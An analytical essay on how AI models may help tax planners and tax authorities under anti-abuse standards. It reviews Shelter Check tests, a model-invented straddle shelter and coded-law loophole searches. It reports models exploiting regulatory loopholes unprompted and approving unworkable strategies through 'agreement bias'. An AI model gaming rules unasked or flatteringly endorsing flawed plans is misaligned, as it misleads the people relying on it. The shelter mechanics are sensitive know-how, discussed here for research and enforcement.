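# AI-Assisted Tax Avoidance and AI-Assisted Enforcement under Open-Textured Anti-Abuse Standards

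## Anti-abuse standards, the two sides, and what gaining means

An anti-abuse standard is a broadly worded legal test that lets a tax authority or court cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that obeys every specific rule but has no substance, or serves a purpose the law did not intend. American courts have applied one since *Gregory v. Helvering* in 1935, and many countries have since put one into statute as a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. Lawyers call such tests open-textured because courts settle the meaning of words like "purpose" and "substance" case by case. The planner is the taxpayer or adviser who designs an arrangement to lower tax. The enforcer, usually the tax authority, applies the standard before a court does. Both now have AI models that can read statutes, draft contracts and give an opinion on whether a transaction has any purpose apart from tax, and it isn't obvious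 which side will gain more under these standards.

Avoidance means lowering tax through legal steps taken openly, which may or may not survive a challenge. Evasion means hiding or falsifying facts. Writers draw these lines in different places. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022), which proposes software to search tax law for loopholes, uses "avoidance" only for strategies that a court would strike down and calls those it would uphold "planning". *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) extends "evasion" to sequences of transactions that look compliant individually but together do nothing except cut tax, even where nobody has lied. The broader definition of avoidance given first is the practical one, because when a planner designs a scheme, nobody knows for certain whether a court will uphold it.

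### A loss on paper

A structure is a set of legal steps (entities, contracts, transfers) arranged to produce a tax result. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, described a fairly simple one in a 2008 notice, which Van Durme and colleagues use as an example. The figures below are illustrative.

An American investor, T, has made a long-term capital gain of $50m and owes 20% of it, $10m, in tax. A foreign investor, F, who pays no US tax, owns an asset that cost $55m and is now worth $5m. F has really lost $50m but has no US tax bill for the loss to reduce.

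1. F puts the asset into a trust. Under section 1015(b) of the tax code the trust takes over F's basis, the cost figure from which the law measures gain and loss. The basis stays at $55m.
2. T pays $5m in cash to become the trust's beneficiary.
3. The asset moves to a second trust, over which T holds powers that make T its owner for tax purposes. The basis is still $55m.
4. The second trust sells the asset to a stranger for $5m. A $50m loss lands on T's return and wipes out the gain.

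T paid $5m and got $5m back. Apart from fees, the only change in T's position is that its tax bill is $10m lower. Each step rests on a provision of the code.

Congress could stop this with a specific rule. Van Durme and colleagues suggest amending section 1015(b) so that in these circumstances the trust's basis is the asset's market value. The basis would then be $5m and the loss zero, and no official would have to ask why T wanted a trust. But the amendment covers only trusts. If a planner can carry F's loss to T through a partnership or a company, Congress would have to write another rule.

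Under an anti-abuse standard, a court would take the four steps together and compare T's position before and after. T bears no more risk, owns nothing new and had no reason to take part except the tax saving. The court would disallow the loss, and would do the same if the planner had used a partnership. But after the money has gone, somebody has to notice the loss on T's return, obtain the trust documents and win the argument.

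### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the two kinds of law by that difference in timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The paper treats a law's complexity as a separate question, so a rule can run to forty pages and a standard can depend on a single fact.

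Kaplow compared rules and standards by their costs. Rules cost more to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use because every adviser who wants to predict the answer and every official who applies the standard must work it out again. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often in the same form, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. A capable model might cut the costs of predicting and applying a standard, for either side.

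In tax, unlike in speeding, people go looking for gaps in the rules. David Weisbach, a tax scholar, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that rule-makers cannot sensibly write a rule for every uncommon transaction, and that when they get one wrong, planners make that transaction common. A background standard covers the transactions nobody thought of, so the rules can be shorter. *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (Weisbach 2002) makes the argument using the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how much declared income shrinks when the tax rate rises and is large where avoidance is easy. Stronger doctrines lower this elasticity, and the tax system wastes less. Weisbach also raises the objection that the doctrines identify avoidance imperfectly, so taxpayers distort their behaviour in response. T might wastefully hold the asset for two years and bear some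 real price risk only to look like an investor, and may pass as one.

A standard's broad reach also makes tax outcomes less predictable. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, an official explanation of the American test, notes that detailed rules let taxpayers and the government compute taxable income with reasonable accuracy, but that courts can deny the benefits of a tax-motivated transaction even if it satisfies those rules to the letter. A standard also does not catch every transaction that looks too clever. In *Summa Holdings*, another of Van Durme and colleagues' examples, exporters had their tax-free retirement accounts own companies whose export commissions were also exempt from tax. The IRS challenged the combination and lost because Congress had expressly enacted both parts.

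In a recent case, the government used both a rule and a standard against the same structure. In December 2018 Liberty Global, the American arm of a telecoms group, carried out four steps in four days under the name Project Soy. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Tenth Circuit Codifies the Reach of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, the first three steps created $4.8bn of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary, which let the company treat a $2.4bn gain on selling that subsidiary as a fully deductible dividend. The Treasury wrote a retroactive regulation to close this gap, but a district court threw it out because the Treasury had issued it without the legally required notice and public comment (KPMG, 2026). The same court then disallowed the deduction under the economic substance doctrine. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit (2026) agreed, rejecting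 the company's argument that the doctrine cannot override the literal terms of the code. The company's claim for a $110m refund therefore failed (Bloomberg Government, *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test*, 2026).

So the standard succeeded where the specific rule had failed on procedural grounds. But it took more than seven years, and the company had made the government's job easier by conceding, as few planners will, that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax.

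### Three tests

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Under the text set out in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026), a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions, both of which leave federal income tax aside. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have had "a substantial purpose" for entering into it. A transaction that fails either condition lacks economic substance, and T's two trusts fail both.

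The section applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and American judges disagree about what that means. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, in November 2025, the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question to settle before the two-part test, as Tax Controversy 360's *Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* explains. The majority in Liberty Global's appeal found the doctrine relevant to any attempt to use the code mechanically for a benefit Congress did not intend. The dissenting judge returned to the issue in an August 2026 filing at the Tenth Circuit, objecting that the majority's reading relies too much on courts and the government to supply the clarity taxpayers need. The IRS made the doctrine easier to invoke in April 2022, when a memorandum removed the requirement that examiners get an executive's approval before asserting it.

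The United Kingdom's GAAR, in the Finance Act 2013, applies to "abusive" arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions concerned. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds the arrangement unreasonable must also decide whether a reasonable person could still think it reasonable. If so, the arrangement stands. Under the Act, signs of abuse include contrived or abnormal steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. The tax authority bears the burden of proof and must put the case to an independent advisory panel before it acts. These rules deliberately make the British test narrower than the American one.

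Tax treaties have their own test, the principal purpose test, which the OECD added to its model treaty in 2017 and many countries have adopted through a multilateral convention. A country may refuse a treaty benefit, such as a lower tax on cross-border dividends, if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of the arrangement. The country must still grant the benefit if doing so would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty provision. The usual target is a letterbox company, which an investor whose own country has no treaty sets up in a country that has one so that the dividends pass through it. The threshold for the authority is low because tax need not be the dominant purpose, and the authority can reasonably infer the purpose from the circumstances without proving what the investor had in mind.

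Under each of the three, the decision depends on facts that the planner largely controls and documents: who bore what risk, what reason is recorded in the board minutes, and whether a step had a use. An official or a model with only the tax return has very little of this information.

### Two positions

On one view, purpose tests favour the enforcer because it can judge substance at scale. A new structure that changes nothing except the tax owed fails the economic substance test for the same reason as an old one, so a planner's ingenuity counts for less than it does against rules. Such structures have been protected by the labour needed to detect them, since someone skilled has to read the contracts behind a return and work out what changed. If models can do that reading at low cost, the enforcer can apply the standard to every large transaction, not only the few it now has time for. The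 enforcer also has data that planners lack. Van Durme and colleagues put the annual intake of the IRS at 261 million tax returns and 4.6 billion information returns (the reports that banks, employers and others file), and confidentiality law closes most of it to outsiders.

On the opposing view, planners use models to invent structures faster than enforcers learn to recognise them. Hemberg and colleagues call the contest an arms race and give the example of BOSS, a widely sold American shelter of the 1990s. The authorities changed their audits to detect it, but the new audits missed the next variant, "Son of BOSS". Van Durme and colleagues fear a faster version, in which large accounting or law firms get a working loophole-finder before the government does and use it quietly for their best-paying clients. They note that such firms can afford the computing more easily than the IRS can. If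 an enforcer screens transactions with a model, a planner can also test drafts on a similar model and keep adjusting them, perhaps by adding a memo on business purpose or a little market risk, until one passes. This is the reshaping that Weisbach described, but a model lets the planner finish it in an afternoon.

The two positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Novelty helps a planner escape notice but does little to protect a structure once an examiner has found that it lacks substance, so the worry about the speed of invention is really a worry about detection. Learning to satisfy the enforcer's model is a different problem, because it could also help a structure pass examination. The optimistic position depends on the model's assessments of substance matching what a court would decide on the full evidence, not just on the model's speed. The article *Regulating Tax Avoidance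 Driven by AI Neural Networks*, which assesses the GAARs of South Africa and other countries against this kind of avoidance, recommends that regulators act early and coordinate across borders.

### What counts as a gain

A simple formula makes the dispute easier to handle. Let S be the tax a structure saves, p the chance that the enforcer examines it, q the chance that the planner loses once examined, k the penalty as a share of the tax, and c the cost of designing and running the structure. The planner's expected value is

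V = S − p·q·(1 + k)·S − c

The planner keeps S unless the arrangement is both examined and defeated, which has probability p·q. The planner then repays S plus a penalty of k·S. The planner bears the cost c in either case. A planner gains from AI if models raise V above what it would have been without them, and loses if they lower it.

As a base case, take T's saving S = $10m, with p = 0.1, q = 0.8, k = 0.4 and c = $0.5m. The values of p, q and c are assumptions meant to be plausible for a taxpayer whom the IRS does not routinely examine. The expected repayment and penalty are 0.1 × 0.8 × 1.4 × $10m, or $1.12m. Subtracting this and c from S gives V = $8.38m, even though the structure would lose in court four times out of five. The structure becomes unprofitable only when p·q exceeds 9.5/14, or about 0.68. With q at 0.8, the enforcer would have to examine about 85% of such structures to reach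 that threshold.

Section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, sets the penalty rate. It adds 20% to the underpaid tax when a transaction lacks economic substance, and 40% when the taxpayer has not adequately disclosed the relevant facts with the return. As Preng and colleagues point out, the penalty is one of strict liability, so good faith and a lawyer's favourable opinion are generally no defence. A planner also cannot wait for the IRS to make contact before disclosing, because an amended return filed after that does not count as disclosure. At k = 0.2 the base case rises to $8.54m, so disclosure is worth $0.16m to the planner. But disclosure also attracts attention, and if it raises the chance of examination from 10% to above roughly 11.7%, the planner does better by not disclosing and risking the higher rate.

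The table changes one term at a time and holds the rest at the base case.

| Term | What moves it | Illustrative change | Planner's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, cost | Cheaper invention of structures | $0.5m to $0.05m | $8.83m |
| p, examination | Better selection of returns; planners' later adaptation pushes it back down | 0.1 to 0.2 | $7.26m |
| q, defeat | Judgment of substance, the evidence on file, proof before a court | 0.8 to 0.4 | $8.94m |
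| k, penalty | Disclosure with the return | 0.4 to 0.2 | $8.54m |
| S, tax saved | How close to the boundary the planner goes | $10m to $7m | $5.72m |

In practice, the terms change together. A planner who can predict the boundary, meaning the degree of aggressiveness at which a court would start to strike structures down, will accept a smaller S in return for a smaller q. Doctored documents can lower both p and q.

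Judgment alone does little for the enforcer in the base case. If a model made the IRS unbeatable in court, raising q from 0.8 to 1, V would fall only to $8.10m, because nine in ten structures would still go unexamined. Judgment matters much more for a company that the enforcer examines every year. With p = 1 and q = 0.8, the structure has an expected value of minus $1.7m, and it pays only if the planner can get q below about 0.68. So it's quite possible for models to help the enforcer against one group of taxpayers and the planner against the other, depending on whether they are better at finding structures or at arguing about them.

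The formula leaves out interest, settlements, reputation and risk aversion. It also treats each structure on its own, which is the simplification that matters most for AI. In the base case, a structure is worth building only if it saves more than about $563,000. If models cut c to $50,000, the threshold drops to about $56,000, and many more taxpayers have something to gain. The government then loses far more revenue than one would estimate from the change in V for a single planner.

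The volume of avoidance also affects p. Chaim (2023), a legal scholar, describes "corporate flooding", in which companies with common shareholders increase their avoidance at the same time and exhaust the tax agency's audit resources, so the chance of examination falls as avoidance grows. Classical deterrence theory assumes the opposite. Cheap avoidance structures could have the same effect even without common shareholders.

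Hemberg and colleagues use a simpler payoff in their simulation of planners and auditors. The planner receives the deductible loss multiplied by one minus an audit score, and the auditor's payoff is the exact negative of that. This is equivalent to setting q to 1 and k and c to zero, so every audited scheme fails without penalty and one side's gain is the other's loss. Outside a simulation, the two sides' gains and losses do not offset exactly. A fall in c benefits the planner, but the treasury loses nothing more unless more structures follow. An enforcer that raises p by flagging everything unusual also catches legitimate arrangements (false positives), whose owners pay advisers to defend them. V excludes those fees and the examiners' time, and both must be subtracted from what the enforcer collects to determine whether there is a gain.

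## How planners use models to produce new structures

To produce a new structure, a planner must gather the legal authorities relevant to a client's position, combine them in a way nobody has tried, propose concrete steps, check that the steps work, write a supporting opinion and carry out the steps. Models can help with all of these tasks except carrying out the steps, but they help with some much more than others. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether a model can propose the steps.

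### Gathering and combining authorities

Gathering legal material is the easiest part to automate. Van Durme and colleagues counted 1.7 million words in the tax code, 11.4 million in the Treasury regulations and about 51,000 decided federal tax cases, more than any lawyer can know. Advisers already use commercial tools for some of this reading. Blue J, a tax research service built on language models, answered nearly 300,000 questions in March 2025, according to company figures in UNSW BusinessThink's *How artificial intelligence is radically reshaping tax law*. Many uses are still mundane. *AI and Other Emerging Technologies for Tax Practitioners*, prepared by Collins, Drenka and colleagues for a practitioners' conference in November 2025, reports that tax teams most commonly start with quick single prompts for jobs such as drafting communications.

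Combining authorities is harder because the relevant ones can be in distant parts of the law. Van Durme and colleagues give an example from the accounting firm PwC, whose clients had cash in foreign subsidiaries and would have owed tax on bringing it home as dividends. Section 956 of the tax code also taxed the American parent if the subsidiary used the cash to buy American property, and it measured the taxable amount by the subsidiary's basis in that property. The IRS had ruled in 1974 that a company which pays for another company's shares with its own stock has a basis of zero in those shares. A low basis normally hurts a taxpayer because it increases the gain on a later sale, but PwC used it to reduce the taxable amount under section 956. The foreign subsidiary gave cash and its own stock to a new American company in return for that company's shares, and claimed a basis of zero in them,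 which made the taxable amount zero. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light.

A library of 100,000 authorities contains just under five billion pairs and about 167 trillion sets of three. If a model could examine each pair for a tenth of a cent (an assumed price), examining them all would cost about $5m. That is half of what T's two trusts saved on a single gain, so a large firm could afford it, though someone would then have to sort the results.

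### The Shelter Check tests

The same three researchers built Shelter Check, a dataset of 36 known American tax strategies, to test whether models can propose the steps (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*). Twenty-nine come from the IRS's public register of listed transactions, which taxpayers must report if they use them. The rest come from court cases, an IRS news release and two drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act. Tax lawyers had to reconstruct the steps because the public descriptions leave out details to avoid giving instructions. Each strategy took at least nine expert hours, and one took 40. At $1,000 an hour, a rate many such lawyers exceed, the work would cost more than $300,000. The researchers have released five strategies and withheld the other 31 so that future models don't train on them, though IRS researchers have all 36.

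Each entry gives the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's circumstances, the goals, the steps (just over four on average) and a legal analysis. The first entry is a version of T's two trusts. In 21 of the 36 entries, the taxpayer relies on what the researchers call legal cleverness, using the wording of the law to escape tax altogether rather than delay it or shift income to someone with a lower rate. The dataset leaves out schemes that depend on a disputed valuation.

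In the easier of two generation tests, the researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked a model to supply it. They tested three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 144 such gaps, with each answer scored from 0 to 3. The best result was a top score on slightly over half the gaps. All three models did better with one solved example in the prompt than with none, but worse with two than with one. A top score required the same step, in substance, as the one removed, so a different step that also worked would have scored lower, and the test may understate what a planner could use. o3 also graded the answers, which is a weakness, although on an earlier sample the grades of a related model, o1, had closely tracked a human expert's.

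A planner would rather have a whole strategy. For this test, the researchers supplied the law, the circumstances and the goals, but no steps. They used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024 and then among the most advanced models, and human experts graded the 72 answers. A strategy earned the top grade if it worked under the authorities given, met the goals and respected basic commercial reality, even if it looked nothing like the original. o1-preview got the top grade on 11 of 36 answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7 of 36. Most of o1-preview's answers scored either 3 or 0, which suits a planner, who can discard the failures and use the successes with little repair.

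These rates overstate how well the models would do on the entire search. Experts had already picked out the few authorities that mattered and trimmed them to the relevant passages, and every prompt had at least one solution. A planner starting from 100,000 authorities has to find the relevant passages without knowing whether a solution exists.

But the two models are also about two years old. Blair-Stanek and colleagues promised to rerun their tests on new models, but as of October 2026 no published rerun of the whole-strategy test appears to exist. A current model given the same prompts would probably do better than 11 in 36, perhaps by a lot.

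The nearest comparison from 2026 is *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, which tested models on real regulations as they stood before an amendment and checked whether the models' strategies used the loophole that the amendment later closed. ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026) reports that the models found and exploited gaps even without being explicitly told to. A strategy that uses the loophole an amendment later closed is good evidence of a real gap in the rule, provided the model's training data did not cover the amendment. It does not show whether a court could have stopped the strategy under a general standard without the amendment.

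Other tests are less directly relevant. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) tested six frontier models on finding flaws in expert-written legal puzzles, and even the best model had only modest success. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tests 19 models on Chinese tax practice, but not on inventing strategies.

### A new structure that would probably lose

The experts found no match for one of o1-preview's top-graded answers in court decisions, IRS documents or other public sources. The 2025 paper calls the answer "entirely novel", but in the version published in March 2026, Blair-Stanek and colleagues call it "apparently novel". The later wording is safer because tax advisers keep their best ideas private.

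The strategy combines a common trust fund with a straddle. A common trust fund is a pool in which a bank invests the assets of several customers together. The fund pays no tax, as InvestmentNews' *Tax Watch* explains, and its gains go to the participants. A straddle is a pair of offsetting positions, such as a bet that the euro will rise and an equal bet that it will fall, so one position, or leg, gains what the other loses. Section 1092 of the tax code limits a taxpayer's ability to claim the loss from closing the losing leg while keeping the winning leg open.

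The prompt came from an older shelter with the same elements, which the IRS's *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003) describes. In that version, two investors who are indifferent to tax join the fund first. The fund sells the winning leg of a straddle, and they take the gain. The next month, a taxpayer buys an 80% share, which reduces the first two investors' shares to 10% each, and the fund sells the losing leg. The taxpayer therefore receives 80% of the loss without having received any of the gain.

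o1-preview reversed the order. The taxpayer joins at the start, takes a share of the loss and leaves before the gain. The fund uses accounting periods shorter than a year, so each sale is shared among whoever belongs to the fund in that period, and it closes both legs within one tax year to stay clear of section 1092.

Suppose T puts $80m into a fund and two charities put in $10m each. The fund enters a straddle, and the market moves until one leg is down $10m and the other is up $10m.

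| Event | T | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pay in | $80m | $10m | $10m |
| March: fund closes the losing leg | $8m loss | $1m loss | $1m loss |
| April: T leaves | receives $80m | stays in | stays in |
| May: fund closes the winning leg | no share | $5m gain | $5m gain |
| Taxable result for the year | $8m loss | $4m gain | $4m gain |
| Real profit or loss | $0 | $0 | $0 |

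T gets the full $80m back in April because the bank's valuation of the fund includes the unsold winning leg, whose gain offsets the loss. T can set the $8m loss against other gains and save $1.6m in tax at a 20% rate. The charities report gains totaling $8m and owe no tax on them. Larger positions would produce a larger loss, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that a sophisticated taxpayer could arrange deductions of any size this way. The example assumes that T owes no tax on withdrawal. If the law reduced T's basis in the fund by the $8m loss, T would have an $8m gain on withdrawal and the benefit would disappear.

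In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, published in November 2025, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme call ChatGPT's strategy "probably a loser in court and likely a reportable transaction". It seems to pose little danger to the Treasury, but they still consider it a wake-up call.

The IRS's 2003 notice makes it fairly easy to see why the strategy would lose. The IRS argued there that the offsetting positions did not change the fund's net economic position and offered no reasonable prospect of profit. That argument works just as well with the sales in the opposite order. T put in $80m, took out $80m and had no reason to join except the loss, so the structure fails both conditions of the economic substance doctrine. The IRS's fallback was to treat such a fund as a partnership and reallocate the gains and losses to match the economics. The notice's reporting duty also covers "substantially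 similar" transactions, so a planner cannot escape it by closing the two legs in different tax years or by using another kind of trust.

A structure can therefore be new, fit every provision in the prompt and still fail an anti-abuse standard. The experts' top grade is consistent with their verdict, because they gave that grade to a strategy for working under the authorities supplied, the same ones that had made the old shelter look possible. The timing trick makes the strategy original but doesn't affect whether T's position changed.

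Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* claims more broadly that AI's literalism is incompatible with doctrines that depend on purpose and economic reality. This experiment is weak evidence for that claim because most of the 36 seeds were schemes the IRS had already listed as abusive, and a model asked for a loss that nobody really bears will naturally return something without substance. Tax savings inside transactions with a genuine business purpose would worry a treasury far more, but nobody appears to have published a test in which a model had to find one.

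### Searching a coded version of the law

Another method is to translate the law into code and use a program to search it, either exhaustively or by sampling. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) tried this on the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich, a scheme that multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

They coded a small set of corporate and tax provisions from several jurisdictions and gave the program three moves: create a subsidiary, license a patent to another company in the group, or transfer the patent. The simulated group starts as one American company with a technology patent. It can earn fixed revenues in four countries, from $700m in the United States to $30m in Ireland, and can also use Bermuda, where it earns nothing. The program built thousands of corporate structures by sampling sequences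 of moves. It then took the structures that operated in all four markets and ranked them by profit after tax.

All of these structures had the same commercial revenue, so their profits should have been nearly equal under a tax system without loopholes. When ranked by profit, however, the structures fell into groups separated by sharp drops. The most profitable group used two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax jurisdictions about 2.9 times per structure, compared with 0.6 or less in every other group. A second program, which learns logical rules from examples, then identified the common pattern, which is the core of the historical scheme. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to the others.

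Unlike a language model, the program applies its rules exactly and records every provision it used. But the researchers chose provisions they knew contained a famous loophole, so the program rediscovered that loophole rather than finding a new one. The bottleneck is translating the law into code. Fratrič and colleagues tried using language models for this, but even the larger ones did not perform well enough, so people still have to write most of the code by hand.

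Anti-abuse standards make the translation even harder. A coder can record that a company is managed from Bermuda, but a judge must decide from evidence whether the group had a substantial purpose for managing it there, and the simulated world contains no evidence. The program ranks structures by after-tax profit minus setup cost, which is S − c in the formula for the planner's expected value, with the chances of examination and defeat set to zero. A search of this kind will therefore return the structures that look best on paper, whether or not they would survive a challenge, much as o1-preview did.

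### What still costs the planner money

Planners need more than an idea to carry out a tax strategy. The common trust fund strategy needs a bank that will run such a fund within the banking regulator's rules, two tax-exempt parties willing to take part, and traders to handle the straddle. Van Durme and colleagues expected many computer-generated strategies to fail because of non-tax law or economics, and to need a human tax lawyer's review.

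That review is expensive. If an expert needs nine hours per draft, the least that any Shelter Check entry took, and 11 in 36 drafts work on paper, as with o1-preview, then each working strategy takes about 29 hours of checking and costs roughly $29,000. This is small compared with the $0.5m assumed earlier as the planner's cost, but a blind search would cost far more. If a model went through all five billion pairs of authorities and flagged one in a million, experts would have 5,000 drafts to read, at a cost of $45m. Models could take over the checking only if they were good at it, and the ones in these tests often approved strategies that experts had designed to fail. For now, it is cheaper to start the generator from a client's circumstances and a short list of promising provisions, which favours firms that already employ people who can draw up that list.

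The legal opinion supporting a tax structure has become much cheaper to produce. Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, observes that models now write legal text of at least median quality, though no benchmark tests the interpretive reasoning behind it. Models can also help strengthen an argument. In preparing Shelter Check, the experts showed their legal analyses to three models and revised the analyses to meet every valid objection. Blair-Stanek and colleagues compare this to advisers working with a colleague until a strategy has a "reasonable basis", the standard that protects a disclosed position from ordinary penalties. Meeting that standard offers little protection against the strict-liability penalty for lack of economic substance.

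Liability deters advisers as well as clients. The 2003 notice warns of penalties for people who prepare returns claiming a shelter's benefits, or who fail to register the shelter or keep the required lists. A taxpayer can ask a chatbot instead of an adviser, at little or no cost. But *Tax Advice and AI* points out that even costly professional advice did not always shield taxpayers from penalties.

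Selling an idea widely creates another problem. An adviser who makes clients promise secrecy, or who offers to refund fees if the IRS wins, turns the strategy into a reportable transaction. Without secrecy, competitors can copy it. Both problems favour using the idea quietly, either for a few large clients, as Van Durme and colleagues feared, or within a company that has its own tax department.

### Closing the gaps first

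Governments can run the same generators. Van Durme and colleagues imagined a judge's clerk, a congressional staffer or an IRS lawyer uploading a draft and having software look for harmful combinations with existing law. Checking one new authority against 100,000 existing ones takes about 50,000 times fewer comparisons than checking all the existing ones against each other. Such a check on the 1974 ruling might have turned up section 956, and the IRS could have limited the ruling to exchanges in which a company pays only with its own stock. A planner can run the same check as soon as a text is public, so the government's head start lasts only as long as the draft stays private. A draft ruling or judgment can stay private for months, but legislatures usually debate bills in public.

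A planner needs a generator to find only one structure that works, while a drafter needs it to find nearly all of them. This is why Van Durme and colleagues would accept more false alarms to miss fewer strategies. But every false alarm uses expert time, and a drafter who reacts to too many of them will write rules that restrict ordinary business. Fratrič and colleagues had this problem on a small scale, as about one in six of the structures their learned rule caught was not among the high-profit ones they wanted to catch. They advise governments to restrict only the most severe cases and to leave the final decision to people.

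Van Durme and colleagues also proposed in 2022 that taxpayers be required to report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the general public. The first publicly disclosed example came three years later from a model behind ChatGPT, which anyone could use, so the proposed duty would not have covered it. However, a tax authority can give the same prompts to the same public models and see roughly what planners see.

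Acting on the results takes longer. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that legal systems close loopholes more slowly than AI could find them, although its author thinks legal tools can still keep up. A general anti-abuse standard eases the problem. Blair-Stanek and colleagues passed the common trust fund strategy to researchers at the IRS. The agency can list such a scheme, require taxpayers to report it and rely on the courts to strike it down. Legislators could then limit their amendments to structures that a court would uphold, such as the exporters' retirement accounts in *Summa Holdings*.

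## How well models judge purpose and economic substance

A tax lawyer can see fairly quickly that the common trust fund strategy never changes T's position. A model that could do the same would help planners discard structures that are bound to lose and help enforcers find them.

A judge applying a purpose test has to establish what happened, consider the steps together, compare the expected pre-tax profit with the tax benefit, infer why the taxpayer took part, and ask what the statute granting the benefit was for. T's two trusts are too easy a case to show the difficulty, but a closer case shows how much the wording of the law leaves open.

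### A share in a ship

A company, R, pays $20m for a share in a leased cargo ship and plans to sell it after three years. The figures are illustrative and in present values. Rent and resale will bring R $22.9m if the shipping market does well and $18.9m if it does badly. Both are equally likely, so R expects $20.9m. After the purchase price and $0.5m in fees, the expected profit before tax is $0.4m. Deductions for the ship's depreciation save R $4m in tax. According to the minutes, R's board wanted to diversify.

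A model needs the relevant facts before it can apply the law. Suppose the seller promised in an email that R would get back exactly $20.3m whatever the market did. R then bears no shipping risk, and after fees it loses $0.2m before tax. The case depends on this email, which is in neither the tax return nor the minutes. A model that reads only those two documents could approve the deal even if it made no errors in reasoning.

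The judge must also decide which steps count as one transaction. Section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include a series of transactions, but it gives no test for where a series begins and ends. If the seller made the promise a month after the sale, R will argue that the promise was a separate bargain. If the judge then leaves the promise out, R looks like an investor taking a real risk.

Comparing profit with tax benefit takes judgment as well as arithmetic. Under the section, a potential for profit counts only if the expected profit before tax is "substantial" in relation to the expected tax benefit, and fees are treated as a cost. Without the promise, the expected profit is $0.4m and the expected tax benefit is $4m, a ratio of 10%, but the section sets no percentage for what is substantial. The profit figure also depends on a forecast that R's own adviser probably wrote, and raising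 the chance of a good market from 50% to 60% doubles the expected profit to $0.8m.

R must also have had a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax. Diversification appears in the minutes, but the adviser promised $4m in savings on the first slide of the presentation. The statute does not specify whose purpose counts inside a company, or how much weight to give the minutes against the slides. The judge has to infer the purpose from behaviour, such as whether anyone at R ever asked about the ship.

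That leaves the question of what the deduction was for. If Congress wrote it to draw money into shipping, a company that buys into a ship for the tax saving is doing what Congress wanted, like the exporters in *Summa Holdings*. If the provision contains only rates and a schedule, a judge has to look for its purpose in committee reports and the rest of the code. Judges disagree about how freely they may do this, as they did in Liberty Global's appeal.

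R's deal very probably fails if the seller made the promise, but good lawyers could disagree if the seller didn't. A useful model has to distinguish these two cases and detect when the document that would show which one applies is missing. The published tests cover only parts of this work, and nearly all of them give the model the facts.

### Checking the Shelter Check strategies

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether models can both propose and check tax strategies. They asked each question in two forms. In the "viable" form, they asked whether a conclusion was potentially viable even if not necessarily correct, which matches the "reasonable basis" standard for disclosed positions. In the "correct" form, they asked whether the conclusion was correct given the information and authorities provided. Many strategies are viable but not correct, so they may avoid penalties and still lose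 in court. In the formula for the planner's expected value, viability affects the penalty k, and correctness affects the chance of defeat q.

The researchers gave the models all 36 strategies, first in their original form and then with one step of each altered so that the strategy could not work. In the altered version of T's two trusts, the foreign investor F, instead of T, gets the power to take the asset out of the second trust, so T no longer counts as the owner for tax purposes and the loss never reaches T's return. An expert would call none of the altered strategies viable, let alone correct. The table shows how many of the 36 each model accepted. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that does not reason at length before answering, served as a baseline for the three reasoning models.

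| Model | Original called correct, no analysis supplied | Original called correct, expert's analysis supplied | Altered version called viable | Altered version called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 26 | 29 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 27 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 33 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 33 | 31 | 11 |

o3 accepted a third of the impossible strategies as viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than half. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this tendency "agreement bias."

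The zeros in the last column prove little, because the researchers rewrote the altered steps until the three reasoning models called none of them correct. They did this because the models had at first made the altered strategies work by assuming facts that nobody had given them. The researchers did not monitor the "viable" answers during the rewriting, so those counts are more informative. If anything, those counts overstate the models' ability, because the rewriting presumably made the flaws more obvious than they would be in a real file. Assuming helpful facts would be especially damaging in a case like R's, which depends on a fact that may be missing.

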